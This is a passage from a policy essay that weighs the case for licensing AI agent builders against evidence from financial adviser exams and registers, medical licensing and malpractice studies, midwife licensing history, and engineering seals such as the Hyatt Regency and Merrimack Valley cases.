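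Most importantly, the study compares people who passed different versions of the Series 66, and even the newer version devoted half its questions to rules and ethics. The result therefore cannot show how much misconduct would follow if NASAA abolished the examination. Rozema's study of the bar examination comes closer to answering that question. It found that the examination made little difference in lawyers' first ten years, which is compatible with the Series 66 result because law graduates have already studied professional rules for years before taking the bar examination.

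The Series 66 study is more useful for deciding what an examination for agent builders should cover than for deciding whether to have one. It suggests including questions about duties to the people an agent could harm, even if engineers think the answers are obvious. But the study measured misconduct such as fraud and rule-breaking, not technical mistakes, and Sutherland acknowledges that advisers who studied more technical material may have given their clients better recommendations.

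### Cheating

Candidates who cheat on an examination do not learn from it. In February 2026 a representative of NYLIFE Securities took the Series 6, an examination for people who sell mutual funds and variable annuities (insurance contracts whose value depends on underlying investments). FINRA found that he wore modified, internet-connected glasses that helped him answer the questions. He had signed a promise beforehand to follow the rules. In August FINRA permanently barred him from the industry. He neither admitted nor denied its findings.

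*FINRA bars NYLIFE rep who used smart glasses to cheat* (Cohen, 2026) describes the case as the first known FINRA case involving such glasses. In July 2022, FINRA barred two people for cheating in online examinations, which it began offering during the pandemic. In 2024, it brought nearly two dozen cases over cheating in continuing education. These numbers are small for an industry of more than 600,000 people, but the number of cheats FINRA missed is unknown.

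A candidate who cheats doesn't learn the syllabus and evades whatever screening the examination provides, but registration still makes that person easier to find and punish afterwards. Cheating would be at least as serious a problem in an examination for people who build AI agents, since many of them could connect smart glasses to a capable model with little help.

### Offenders who find new jobs

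An alternative to trying to improve people beforehand is to keep them out after they have misbehaved. Egan and colleagues used BrokerCheck, FINRA's free public register, to examine how well this works. They followed about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. They counted six of BrokerCheck's 23 categories of disclosure as misconduct, including regulatory offences, criminal offences and customer disputes resolved in the customer's favour.

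About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with others at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time. Regulators therefore held records that helped predict new misconduct.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much misconduct expulsion could prevent. If the 7% of advisers with past misconduct offend at five times the average rate, they account for about 35% of new cases. Expelling all of them would therefore prevent about a third of new misconduct at best, because people with clean records commit the rest. It would also end the careers of many who would not have offended again. At an average of 44 cases per 10,000 advisers a year, only about 2.2% of past offenders would have a new case in any one year. Expelling only those with the worst records would be fairer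 but would prevent less.

Employers already punish misconduct quite severely, and about half of advisers who commit it lose their jobs. But 44% of those who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year. Their new firms tend to pay less, employ more people with records of misconduct and be less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms in effect specialise in misconduct and depend on customers who do not know how to check an adviser's record.

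Dismissal therefore moves some offenders to firms where their colleagues are less likely to object. An examination may also do the least good at these firms, since the older Series 66 often made no difference where misconduct was common. To reach these offenders, a regulator would have to supervise the firms that hire them as well as the individuals.

### Brokers who left FINRA but not finance

Losing a FINRA registration does not necessarily end a career in finance. The United States divides responsibility for people who sell financial products among several regulators, and the same person may be on more than one register. Honigsberg and colleagues describe three main systems:

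| | Brokers | Investment advisers | Insurance sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | FINRA | SEC or a state | States |
| Duty to customers | Act in the customer's best interest | Fiduciary duty | Usually only to recommend suitable products |
| Public record | BrokerCheck | A similar federal website | Separate state databases, few of which reveal an individual's misconduct |
| Employer's responsibility | Firm answers for its brokers | Firm answers for its advisers | Insurance companies have little or none |

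Earlier researchers often treated anyone who disappeared from FINRA's register as having left the industry. Honigsberg and colleagues checked this by matching the registers of brokers and advisers with records of more than two million insurance sellers. Of 456,906 people who gave up their FINRA registration between 2012 and 2022 and did not return, 26.5% were registered with another financial regulator.

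One of them had lost his clients' money and, according to FINRA, sent them false account statements to stop them withdrawing what remained. FINRA barred him from brokerage firms in 2008. Two years later the CFTC fined him $150,000 and made him promise never to apply for registration in its markets. In July 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance licence in Florida, including one for variable annuities. His insurance licence dated from 1978, so he had not needed to pass an entry check after FINRA barred him.

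Economists call this regulatory leakage, the movement of people or activity from a regulated area to a less regulated one. Honigsberg and colleagues measured it by tracking brokers for a year after serious misconduct, such as a criminal or regulatory offence or a dismissal following allegations. They compared these brokers with others at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Brokers with no other registration became 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points more likely to leave FINRA's system. Those who also held an insurance licence became almost 36 points more likely to leave.

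Honigsberg and colleagues then studied an attempt to push the worst offenders out. In 2018 FINRA proposed requiring firms to consult it before hiring a broker with a criminal conviction or with two or more serious events in five years, such as settlements or fines of at least $15,000. In 2019 it proposed a rule that could require firms employing many such brokers to set money aside for customers' claims. FINRA adopted both rules in 2021, but firms began dismissing people earlier, so the researchers measured the effect from 2018, comparing brokers who met FINRA's definition of high risk with colleagues who did not.

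In 2019, high-risk brokers with insurance licences were nearly 7.5 percentage points more likely to leave FINRA's system than colleagues who also sold insurance but were not classed as high-risk. High-risk brokers without an insurance licence were no more likely to leave than before. Of the targeted brokers who left after 2018, 98% remained registered to sell insurance, and Honigsberg and colleagues say that none had left financial services.

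These figures may be unreliable. The summary statistics for the main data cover only people who were still registered with some regulator in 2022. If the researchers traced the high-risk brokers through the same data, they could not have found any who had left finance altogether. This would also explain why the 98% is so much higher than the 26.5% for all departing brokers.

The comparison between brokers with and without insurance licences may have the same problem. Honigsberg and colleagues put a broker's chance of withdrawing in any year at under 1%, but more than 450,000 withdrawals in ten years is at least 4% a year of the 1.1 million brokers in the data. The comparison seems to omit most people who left finance completely, which would make brokers without an insurance licence look less likely to leave than they were.

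The proposals also appear to have pushed out fewer people than the abstract suggests. The abstract refers to "thousands" of departures, but only 4,062 brokers met FINRA's definition in 2018, and a 7.5-percentage-point increase among all of them would be about 300 people.

Leakage still looks real, even if it is smaller than the headline figure. Of the 58,034 former brokers Honigsberg and colleagues found in insurance, 5,984 (10.3%) had a record of serious misconduct, compared with about 4.5% of all FINRA brokers in their data. These counts do not depend on what happened to people who left finance.

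Most former brokers who moved into insurance had licences for its riskier products. About 92% could sell annuities and 76% could sell variable annuities. Fewer than 15% could sell home, car or similar insurance, where a dishonest stockbroker's move could be harmless, or even desirable. Because a licence does not prove that someone uses it, the researchers looked up 100 of these people at random and found at least 60 selling insurance products.

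The only evidence on former brokers' later conduct comes from Texas, where about nine insurance sellers in 10,000 had new misconduct recorded in a year. An earlier record of misconduct, in insurance or as a broker, raised that figure by about 109 in 10,000. Once the researchers allowed for past misconduct, former brokers were less likely to offend than other insurance sellers. Barring someone from brokerage protects customers who would have bought shares from that person, but the same person may then sell insurance to other customers under a less attentive regulator.

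A register of agent builders would have similar gaps if it covered only one industry or one country. Someone who lost permission to build agents for banks could still build them for estate agencies. Software is also easier to move across borders than a sales job that depends on local customers.

### Whether anyone consults the register

Public registers are also supposed to let customers protect themselves, without action by a regulator, by looking up advisers and avoiding those with bad records. In principle this helps, since past misconduct predicts new misconduct. But firms that employ many offenders survive, which suggests that some customers do not check the register or do not understand what they find. Egan and colleagues found more misconduct at firms that advise ordinary savers and in counties with older or less educated residents.

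People who ask an AI model to recommend a financial adviser may still be sent to firms with a record of misconduct. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) checked the advisory firms that models recommended against the SEC's records of convictions, regulatory sanctions and court findings. When the models could not search the web, 39.4% of the recommended firms that could be matched to the records had at least one such entry, compared with 5.1% of all firms on the register. With web search, the share fell below the register's average.

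The researchers suspect that models recall the firms people have written about most, and that enforcement attracts coverage. Size may also contribute, since a large firm is better known and has more employees who can get into trouble. Whatever the cause, publishing a firm's disciplinary record online did not ensure that it counted against the firm.

Some registers contain too little to be worth consulting. When Honigsberg and colleagues asked state insurance regulators for data on misconduct, most refused, often saying that the information was confidential or that they did not track it. Some of the few that sent anything had kept records for only a short time, in one case five days. Texas was the exception because it publishes complaints.

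### The same rules under a different regulator

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, provides a test of enforcement separate from the rules. In January 2012, it moved investment advisory firms managing between $25 million and $100 million from SEC oversight to state oversight. Their fiduciary duty and the other rules stayed the same. Congress made the change to give the SEC more time for hedge funds and similar businesses, not because of how the firms it moved had behaved.

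Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared customer complaints about investment advisers that moved out of SEC oversight with complaints about similar firms that stayed. The annual complaint rate for the firms that moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, an increase of 30 to 40% on the average rate. More of the complaints alleged breaches of fiduciary duty, and customers claimed larger losses.

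Charoenwong and colleagues found that complaints rose most in states whose regulators had fewer resources, and about firms located farther from the regulator. Complaints could have risen without worse conduct if customers found state regulators more approachable or state officials were better at discovering problems, but the increase should then have been largest where regulators were strong and close at hand. State regulators were also less likely to follow up a complaint. The increase was greater among advisers who already had complaints against them and at firms serving less sophisticated clients.

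Medium-sized firms in Wyoming and New York stayed with the SEC because Wyoming did not register advisers and New York did not examine them. When the researchers compared medium-sized firms in other states only with these firms, they still found the same increase.

The size of the effect is less certain, and Charoenwong and colleagues call it suggestive. They accept that part of the difference could be an improvement among the firms still under the SEC, which had fewer firms to watch after the change and may have supervised them better.

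Still, this is the strongest evidence from the securities industry that supervision affects conduct. The 2012 change altered who supervised the advisers and how closely, but it left their legal duties the same and did not require them to take a different examination or join a less informative register. A law that required agent builders to register but gave the regulator no money to investigate them would omit the part of the American system best supported by evidence.

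## What medical examinations, discipline and malpractice law achieve

Doctors are easier to study than financial advisers because hospitals record who treated each patient and whether the patient died, while a client may never discover that advice was bad. American doctors also face several kinds of control at once, and researchers have studied some of them separately.

| Control | Who applies it | What it does |
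|---|---|---|
| Licence | State medical board | Makes it illegal to practise without permission, which generally requires a medical degree and a pass in a three-part national examination |
| Specialist certification | A private body, such as the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) | States that a doctor has passed a further examination in a specialty |
| Renewal of certification | The same private body | Tests certified doctors again during their careers |
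| Discipline | State medical board | Restricts, suspends or revokes a licence |
| Malpractice suit | An injured patient, through the courts | Makes the doctor, or the doctor's insurer, pay damages |

A doctor can lose certification and keep the licence, or lose a lawsuit and keep both.

### Examination scores and patients' deaths

Patients of newly trained doctors who do well in ABIM's certification examination are less likely to die than patients of those who do badly. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) matched the scores of 6,898 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital patients, to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The hospitalists had finished training between 2016 and 2018. The study compared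 doctors at the same hospital, so the result cannot simply mean that high scorers work at better hospitals. It also adjusted for differences in patients and in doctors' experience.

Of the patients, 3.5% died within seven days of admission. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8% less likely to die in that time than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, a difference of about three deaths per 1,000 admissions. They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within a week of discharge. After 30 days, they were only 3.5% less likely to have died, but many more patients had died by then, so the difference was still about three deaths per 1,000 admissions. The high scorers seem to have prevented deaths rather than just delayed them by a few weeks, although the margin of error at 30 days is wide.

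Supervisors' ratings were much less informative. At the end of training, supervisors rate each doctor on abilities ranging from medical knowledge to professionalism. Gray and colleagues found no link between these ratings and patients' deaths or readmissions, even when they used only the rating for knowledge, which the examination also measures. They could not rule out a small link, because their margin of error includes a death rate up to 5.2% lower among patients of highly rated doctors.

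Bradley Gray, the lead author, blamed the raters' subjective judgement. Supervisors may also dislike giving a bad mark to someone they work with every day. An employer that certified its own agent builders would have the same reason to be lenient, and an upcoming product launch could add to it. FINRA told Susquehanna, without offering evidence, that in-house training was no substitute for an examination. This result gives that position a little support.

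Doctors take the licensing examination earlier and must pass it to practise. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) studied 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2017 and 2019. Each patient had one of five common, dangerous conditions, such as a heart attack, a stroke or pneumonia, and 2.7% died in hospital. Patients whose doctor had scored one standard deviation higher had 6% lower odds of dying, or between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average doctor and one who outscores five in six.

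Abulela and colleagues also estimated that about 12% of the variation in patients' chances of dying lay between hospitals, 5% between doctors, and the rest between patients of the same doctor. Differences between doctors could not account for much of the total, because a very sick patient is in danger under any doctor. Even so, the same estimates imply that patients of a doctor one standard deviation worse than average have about one and a half times the usual odds of dying.

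That is much larger than the 6% difference for examination scores, and adding the scores to the model left the estimated variation between doctors almost unchanged. This is probably both because the examination doesn't measure most of what makes one doctor safer than another and because some doctors have sicker patients in ways the data don't record.

Another result from Pennsylvania is a reason for caution about all of these correlations. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, after adjusting for examination scores. This is more likely to be a selection effect than a sign that foreign medical schools are better, because doctors who move to America, pass its examinations and find a hospital job are an unusually determined group. Selection could also explain part of the advantage of high scorers. Patients of certified doctors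 also did somewhat better than those of uncertified doctors, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Internists can keep their board certification by taking a long examination every ten years or, since 2022, by answering up to 30 open-book questions every three months. Those who choose the questions get immediate feedback on their answers and a pass or fail after five years. ABIM (2025) announced a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists who chose this option. Patients of the doctors in the top quarter by score had a seven-day death rate 8% lower than patients of those in the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions.

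The study compared doctors' scores with the outcomes of patients they had treated in the two years before the questions began. Answering the questions cannot have helped those patients, so the study is evidence that the assessment can identify better doctors, but it does not test whether the assessment improves them. A proper test of that would compare doctors who must renew their certification with similar doctors who do not have to.

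Examining bodies stand to gain from such results. Gray, who works for ABIM, was also the corresponding author of the 2025 study, and Abulela and colleagues did their research within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls the licensing examination's data. It is somewhat reassuring that two organisations reached similar findings and that Gray's co-authors included a Harvard researcher. Still, ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) claims that one can "draw a straight line" from good examination results to good patient outcomes, which is more than a correlation can support.

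Everyone in these studies had already qualified to practise. Abulela and colleagues point out that the link would probably look stronger if the data included people who failed the licensing examination. That is plausible, but nobody can check it because those people do not treat patients.

Even if high scores did cause better care, a much stricter pass mark would save few lives. Suppose ABIM's examination were compulsory, a regulator barred the lowest-scoring quarter of the hospitalists in Gray and colleagues' study, and the remaining doctors took over their patients. If death rates fall evenly as scores rise, this would prevent roughly one death per 2,000 admissions. The delays from losing a quarter of the doctors could easily cause more deaths than that.

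### When states began to license midwives

The history of American midwives helps show what happens when a government introduces a licence. Comparisons of scores among people who already have one cannot show this. At the start of the twentieth century, most states let anyone deliver babies for money. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require a licence, at different times. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared the change in deaths in childbirth after each state's law with the trend in states that had not changed theirs.

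They found that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8%. On average about 648 women died for every 100,000 live births, so the laws prevented roughly 44 deaths per 100,000 births. Before the First World War midwives attended about 40% of births and doctors attended many of the others, which implies that deaths among midwives' own patients fell by about 18%.

Anderson and colleagues looked for other explanations. Maternal deaths had not been falling unusually fast in states that were about to pass a law. If hygiene had been improving generally, deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but they did not. More women were giving birth in hospitals instead of at home during these years, but the number of hospital cots did not rise noticeably when a state introduced licensing.

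The estimate for the later part of the period is harder to believe. After 1919 the estimated effect was still about 6%, but by 1935 midwives attended only 11 to 13% of births. If both figures are right, licensing must have halved deaths among midwives' patients, unless midwives attended a much larger share of the deaths than of the births. Such a large effect from licensing seems unlikely but is possible, since Swedish research that Anderson and colleagues cite attributes a 46% reduction in some kinds of maternal death to trained midwives.

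State laws set very different requirements for midwives. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they were known for calling a doctor when a birth went wrong. California, Washington and Wisconsin required both a diploma from a midwifery school and an examination. One surviving Wisconsin examination has 12 questions, including one about the symptoms of kidney trouble in pregnancy.

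Requiring an examination made no detectable difference to maternal deaths, which fell by about 5% both in states that required midwives to pass an examination but not to hold a diploma and in states that required only basic instruction. Deaths fell by about 13% where midwives had to graduate from a school, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that any of these laws worked better than the others. The states that required only basic instruction were also mostly southern, so they differed from the rest in more than their licensing rules.

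Midwives' training focused on hygiene, recognising danger and calling a doctor in time, and several states banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs. Licensing therefore limited what midwives could attempt as well as who could practise. After licensing, deaths from puerperal fever, an infection following childbirth, fell by about 8%, and deaths from other causes by about 7%. The equivalent limit for agent builders would be a rule about which tasks an agent must hand over to a person, and it might matter more than the difficulty of the entrance examination.

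Enforcement may have mattered too. The laws reduced maternal deaths by about 9% in larger towns and cities, where by many accounts officials enforced them more strictly, but by less than 4% elsewhere. That difference could be due to chance, although it fits what Charoenwong and colleagues found when investment advisers moved to less well-funded regulators. The effect also grew with time, from 6 or 7% after a year or two to between 8 and 11% after five years or more, so a state that judged its law after the first year would have underestimated its long-term effect.

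Licensing does not seem to have reduced the number of professional midwives, and may have increased it slightly. But the census did not count most of the untrained relatives and neighbours who helped at births, and they were the people the laws were most likely to discourage.

Doctors had campaigned for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. They blamed midwives for puerperal fever, even though studies at the time found that women died more often under doctors than under trained midwives. Doctors, whom most states already licensed, used forceps too freely and carried infections from their other patients. The laws still appear to have saved lives, even though doctors were lobbying against their competitors, partly on false grounds.

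Making an existing licence stricter has achieved less than introducing one. Anderson and colleagues cite research which found that American air force recruits from states with strict rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work cost more in those states. Most people who build AI agents face no entry requirement, so their position is closer to that of midwives in 1900 than to that of modern dentists.

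Some licensing laws let more people into a profession. In a working paper on births between 1989 and 2021, Kiser studied states that created a licence for midwives who are not nurses, which gave women another type of professional to choose. Home births rose by 20 to 30%, with little sign of an effect on the health of mothers or babies. The effect of a licence evidently depends on what the law allowed before.

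### What medical boards miss

Once doctors have qualified, licensing protects patients from dangerous doctors only if someone is willing to revoke their licences. State medical boards discipline about 0.5% of American doctors each year and impose a severe penalty, such as suspension or loss of a licence, on about 0.1% (McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues, 2023, *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*). Like the figures for lawyers, these leave out misconduct that nobody acted on.

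A regulator can fail to stop misconduct even when another professional reports it, as supporters of professional regulation hope they will. In 2010 a nurse told Michigan's board that Farid Fata, a cancer specialist, was giving patients drugs they did not need. About a year later the state wrote to her that it had found no wrongdoing. Fata was deliberately giving patients false diagnoses of cancer and treating them with chemotherapy and radiation. He continued for another two years, until his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit and federal investigators closed his practice. A court sentenced him to 45 years in prison.

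Patients in Texas began accusing a neurologist of sexual misconduct in 2001, and at least 17 eventually did. A jury acquitted him in one criminal case, and another ended in a plea agreement. In 2004 the state board barred him from contact with female patients for ten years but let him keep his licence. Its former president said the board could not afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid an expensive appeal. The neurologist was treating women again in 2014. He lost his licence in 2018, after a male patient also accused him.

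These cases are extreme, but they share some features with many others. McIntosh and colleagues cite a study of 280 cases of serious wrongdoing by doctors. In 97% of them the doctor offended repeatedly, and in at least 20% somebody had ignored a report. Doctors who offend repeatedly are more likely to be caught, so the 97% figure probably overstates the proportion of offenders who do so. Even so, many of these patients were harmed after someone could have intervened.

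Losing a licence is not always permanent either. Depending on the offence, between 20 and 39% of doctors investigated for severe wrongdoing later practised again, some of them in another state. Honigsberg and colleagues found the same regulatory leakage among brokers, although medical boards all license the same profession and could in principle refuse offenders from other states.

Boards impose severe penalties more often when they have enough money and staff, are independent of regional government, or have members who are not doctors. Severe penalties are not proof that patients are safer, but more of them probably would not have made matters worse in Michigan or Texas. McIntosh's team asked a panel of 40 board members and staff what would help, and the panel agreed on 56 measures. Some of these need no new laws. For example, boards could publicise their work, since most Americans do not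 know that medical boards exist.

A regulator that waited for complaints about the builders of AI agents would probably receive even fewer than medical boards do. A patient knows the doctor's name even without having heard of the board, but someone harmed by an agent's mistake may not know who built it.

### What lawsuits change

A patient can sue without waiting for a medical board. To win, the patient must generally show that the doctor fell below the profession's customary standard of care and that this caused an injury. The threat of paying damages should make doctors more careful, but *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* reports that most people with genuine injuries never claim and that some invalid claims succeed. Insurance weakens the threat further, because careless doctors rarely pay the damages themselves.

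Legal standards may still affect care. States have defined negligence in different ways, for example by comparing a doctor with others nearby or with doctors across the country. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital discharge records to study the effects of changes in these definitions. They found some evidence that treatment improved when states required more of doctors, and detected no decline when states required less or capped damages for harms such as pain and suffering.

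If those results are right, the content of the standard matters more than the size of the payment. This may be because doctors learn from a higher legal standard what good care looks like and remember it after the law relaxes. However, the evidence for improvement is tentative, and a decline may have gone undetected.

Other research mostly finds no benefit from greater legal risk. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. Of the 12 that used measures such as patient satisfaction or adherence to recommended procedures, seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses.

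*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, argues that combining such different studies may have hidden real effects. Some of the studies examined subtle changes in state law, while others compared insurance premiums or numbers of claims. The editorial also observes that doctors tend to understand the law poorly and do not respond much to differences in their actual risk. If doctors have not noticed a reform, studying its effects is a poor way to test whether lawsuits can influence them.

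The American military provides a sharper contrast, because federal law prevented active-duty soldiers from suing over treatment by military doctors at a base hospital. Their families could sue over treatment at the same hospital, and soldiers could sue if a civilian hospital treated them. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups. They also studied the closure of several base hospitals, which moved soldiers from doctors they could not sue to doctors they could.

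Frakes and Gruber studied data on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and found that hospital spending was about 5% lower on patients who could not sue. These patients also had 22% fewer diagnostic tests, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the research, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients from the lack of legal protection.

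Soldiers are healthier than most patients and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, so the results may not apply everywhere. The doctors also treated soldiers' families, who could sue, and careful habits formed with them might have carried over to the soldiers, who could not. The doctors still had superiors and professional reputations, so the study measures what lawsuits add to other controls. In this setting, they added tests and cost without visibly improving health. Michael Frakes worked on all three studies, so they are not independent of one another.

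Economists call the extra tests defensive medicine, meaning care that doctors choose mainly to protect themselves from legal claims. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes two forms. Doctors practise positive defensive medicine when they order additional tests or procedures, and negative defensive medicine when they refuse to perform risky ones. The negative form can be worse for patients, because those in the greatest danger may need the procedures that doctors most want to avoid.

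Defensive medicine can be a sensible choice for the doctor. The review *Defensive Medicine* describes research in which doctors who spent an average of about $39,000 per hospital stay had a 0.3% chance of a claim in a year, compared with 1.5% for those who spent about $20,000. That difference would be enough to persuade a worried doctor to spend more, although the extra spending may have prevented mistakes as well as lawsuits, and the two groups may have had different patients.

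The same review cites a detailed estimate that put the national cost at $55 billion in 2008, or 2.8% of health spending. Such figures are uncertain. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* notes that results differ depending on how researchers measure legal risk.

Agent builders who could be sued personally might also protect themselves in ways that help nobody. They could make an agent ask its user to approve every trivial step, until the user approved everything without reading it. Capable engineers might refuse to work on agents for hospitals and leave the job to less cautious people. But extra testing could be more useful in software than it was for the soldiers. One more test might have revealed the fault in Knight Capital's router, and a company can repeat a software test at little cost, whereas repeating some medical scans exposes the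 patient to more radiation.

### One doctor, one patient, one outcome

Researchers can detect differences of a few deaths per 1,000 patients because medical records link each patient's outcome to an individual practitioner. Thousands of doctors treat the same few conditions, and deaths can be compared across hospitals. Researchers can also use records of age and other illnesses to adjust, at least roughly, for how sick each patient was.

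The connection is weaker than it used to be. Anderson and colleagues chose to study the early twentieth century partly because a woman then usually gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife, who was solely responsible for her. A modern hospital patient depends on many specialists. Abulela and colleagues found that differences between hospitals accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in deaths as differences between doctors. If AI companies differ in the same way, improving how the worst companies work could prevent more harm than examining their engineers.

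It would be difficult to find out whether registering builders reduces failures, because many people contribute to each agent and the supplier of its model may replace the model with a newer version while the agent is in use. Agents also do different kinds of work, such as issuing refunds or editing software, so they have no common measure of failure comparable to a death rate. To compare registered builders with unregistered ones, a regulator would need to look at agents that did similar work and have a record of who made each substantial change, what task the agent had and what went wrong.

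Personal accountability can also lead people to falsify the records it depends on. In the early twentieth century, doctors and midwives were likely to be blamed when a patient died of puerperal fever, so they sometimes gave another cause on the death certificate, such as peritonitis. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that licensing midwives made this misreporting more common. But agent builders often design the logs that investigators would need, and a builder who could lose a licence because of a log should not be the only person with a copy.

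## Engineering licences and the attempt to license software engineers

Many people work on a bridge or an AI agent, so it can be hard to tell who was responsible after a failure. Engineering licensing addresses this by requiring one qualified person to sign the plans and take responsibility for everything in them. Some American engineers wanted the same arrangement for software. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013, but hardly anyone took the exam.

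### The engineer's seal

American states license engineers under the title "professional engineer". Requirements vary, but Thornton (2012), in *Professional Licensure for Software Engineers*, describes the usual route. A candidate earns a four-year degree from an accredited programme, passes an examination on the fundamentals of engineering, gains about four years of experience and then passes a second examination on professional practice. Both examinations test for minimal competence, and many state boards report only whether the candidate passed.

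The licence entitles the engineer to use a personal seal, a stamp that counts as a signature on plans and reports. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals explained that, under the state law of the time, engineers who sealed any document for a project became responsible for all the project's engineering, unless they attached a signed statement limiting their responsibility to particular documents. Sealing plans that the engineer had neither prepared nor personally supervised was a crime.

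Only the person who approves the design needs a licence, however many others worked on it. FINRA's rule for trading algorithms makes a similar distinction but has no equivalent of the engineer's seal.

In most states the licence does not specify a branch of engineering. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, explain that engineers must judge for themselves whether they are competent to take on a job, and that the state can fine them or revoke their licences if they go beyond their competence.

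### The industrial exemption

Every US state licenses engineers, but about 80% of American engineers never seek a licence, according to an estimate quoted by IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers. Most do not need one because of the industrial exemption, which lets employees of manufacturers and other businesses do engineering work for their employer without a licence. Some states separately exempt public utilities, such as gas and electricity companies. In January 2019 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which campaigns against these exemptions, counted 53 states and territories that allowed some form of exemption and 16 states that exempted utilities.

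The exemption began as a compromise. Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, when unqualified people were calling themselves engineers and surveying irrigation works. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) reports that professional associations then led the campaign for licensing elsewhere and that employers mostly resisted it. Employers were willing to accept licensing if they could keep using unlicensed people for most tasks.

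One reasonable argument for treating employees differently is that their employers can judge their competence. A family that hires an engineer to inspect a house cannot easily tell a good one from a fraud, but a car manufacturer with hundreds of engineers can. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* makes this point about programmers, observing that most independent developers sell their services to companies that can recognise a charlatan. The argument's weakness is that an employer's judgement mainly protects the employer, and people injured by a faulty product had no part in choosing its designer.

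### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The building had licensed engineers and sealed drawings, which shows that requiring an engineer's signature does not always prevent such a collapse.

The walkways hung from the ceiling, with the fourth-floor walkway directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways and supported each one separately. The steel company had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods, one from the roof to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower. The lower walkway would then hang from the upper one, which doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway.

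Daniel Duncan, the engineer in charge of the structural work, accepted the change without making the necessary calculations. When a technician at his firm asked about it, he replied that two rods were "basically the same" as one. His superior, Jack Gillum, had put his seal on the structural drawings without checking the one that showed these connections or making sure that somebody else had. Even the original connections did not meet the city's building code.

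The firm had another chance to find the mistake when part of the roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the steel in the roof.

Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision. Gillum was held responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own. The engineers had argued that steel companies customarily design such connections. The court answered that the law exempted the steel company's employees from licensing, so it could not be read as letting them relieve a licensed engineer of responsibility.

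The seal therefore determined who was accountable, even though an architect, an engineering firm and a steel company had all handled the design. A similar rule would be useful for AI agents, whose parts come from several companies. The engineers lost their licences for "conscious indifference to a professional duty", a standard that the court accepted and that spares honest mistakes. The court added that the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen, because they breached their duty when the design went into the building. A board with the same power over agent builders could act against someone who approved an untested agent, even if the agent had not yet harmed anyone.

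The board filed its complaint two and a half years after the collapse. Gillum had sealed the drawing without reading it, even though he risked losing his licence. Other engineers may have found dangerous errors because they had to sign, but those cases do not end up in court.

### The Merrimack Valley explosions

By contrast, nobody had to seal the plans for the gas project that led to the explosions in Massachusetts on 13 September 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major pipeline accidents, published its early findings in *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018).

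Columbia Gas supplied homes in the area at about half a pound per square inch, from pipes at about 75 pounds per square inch. Regulators between the high-pressure and low-pressure pipes measured the pressure on the low side through sensing lines and opened wider when it fell. On the day of the accident, a crew disconnected an old iron pipe that still had the sensing lines attached. As the pressure in the disused pipe dropped, the regulators opened completely and let high-pressure gas into the pipes serving homes. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed one person and sent at least 21 to hospital.

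The plans for the work did not mention the sensing lines. The company engineer who prepared them had no licence, and Massachusetts did not require one for utility work. He had not looked at the drawings that showed the lines and knew little about what would happen if the lines stopped working. Another department had the maps, and he did not know whether his own department could see them. Columbia Gas's review procedure let the engineering department decide whether the department with the maps needed to take part, and he thought it did not.

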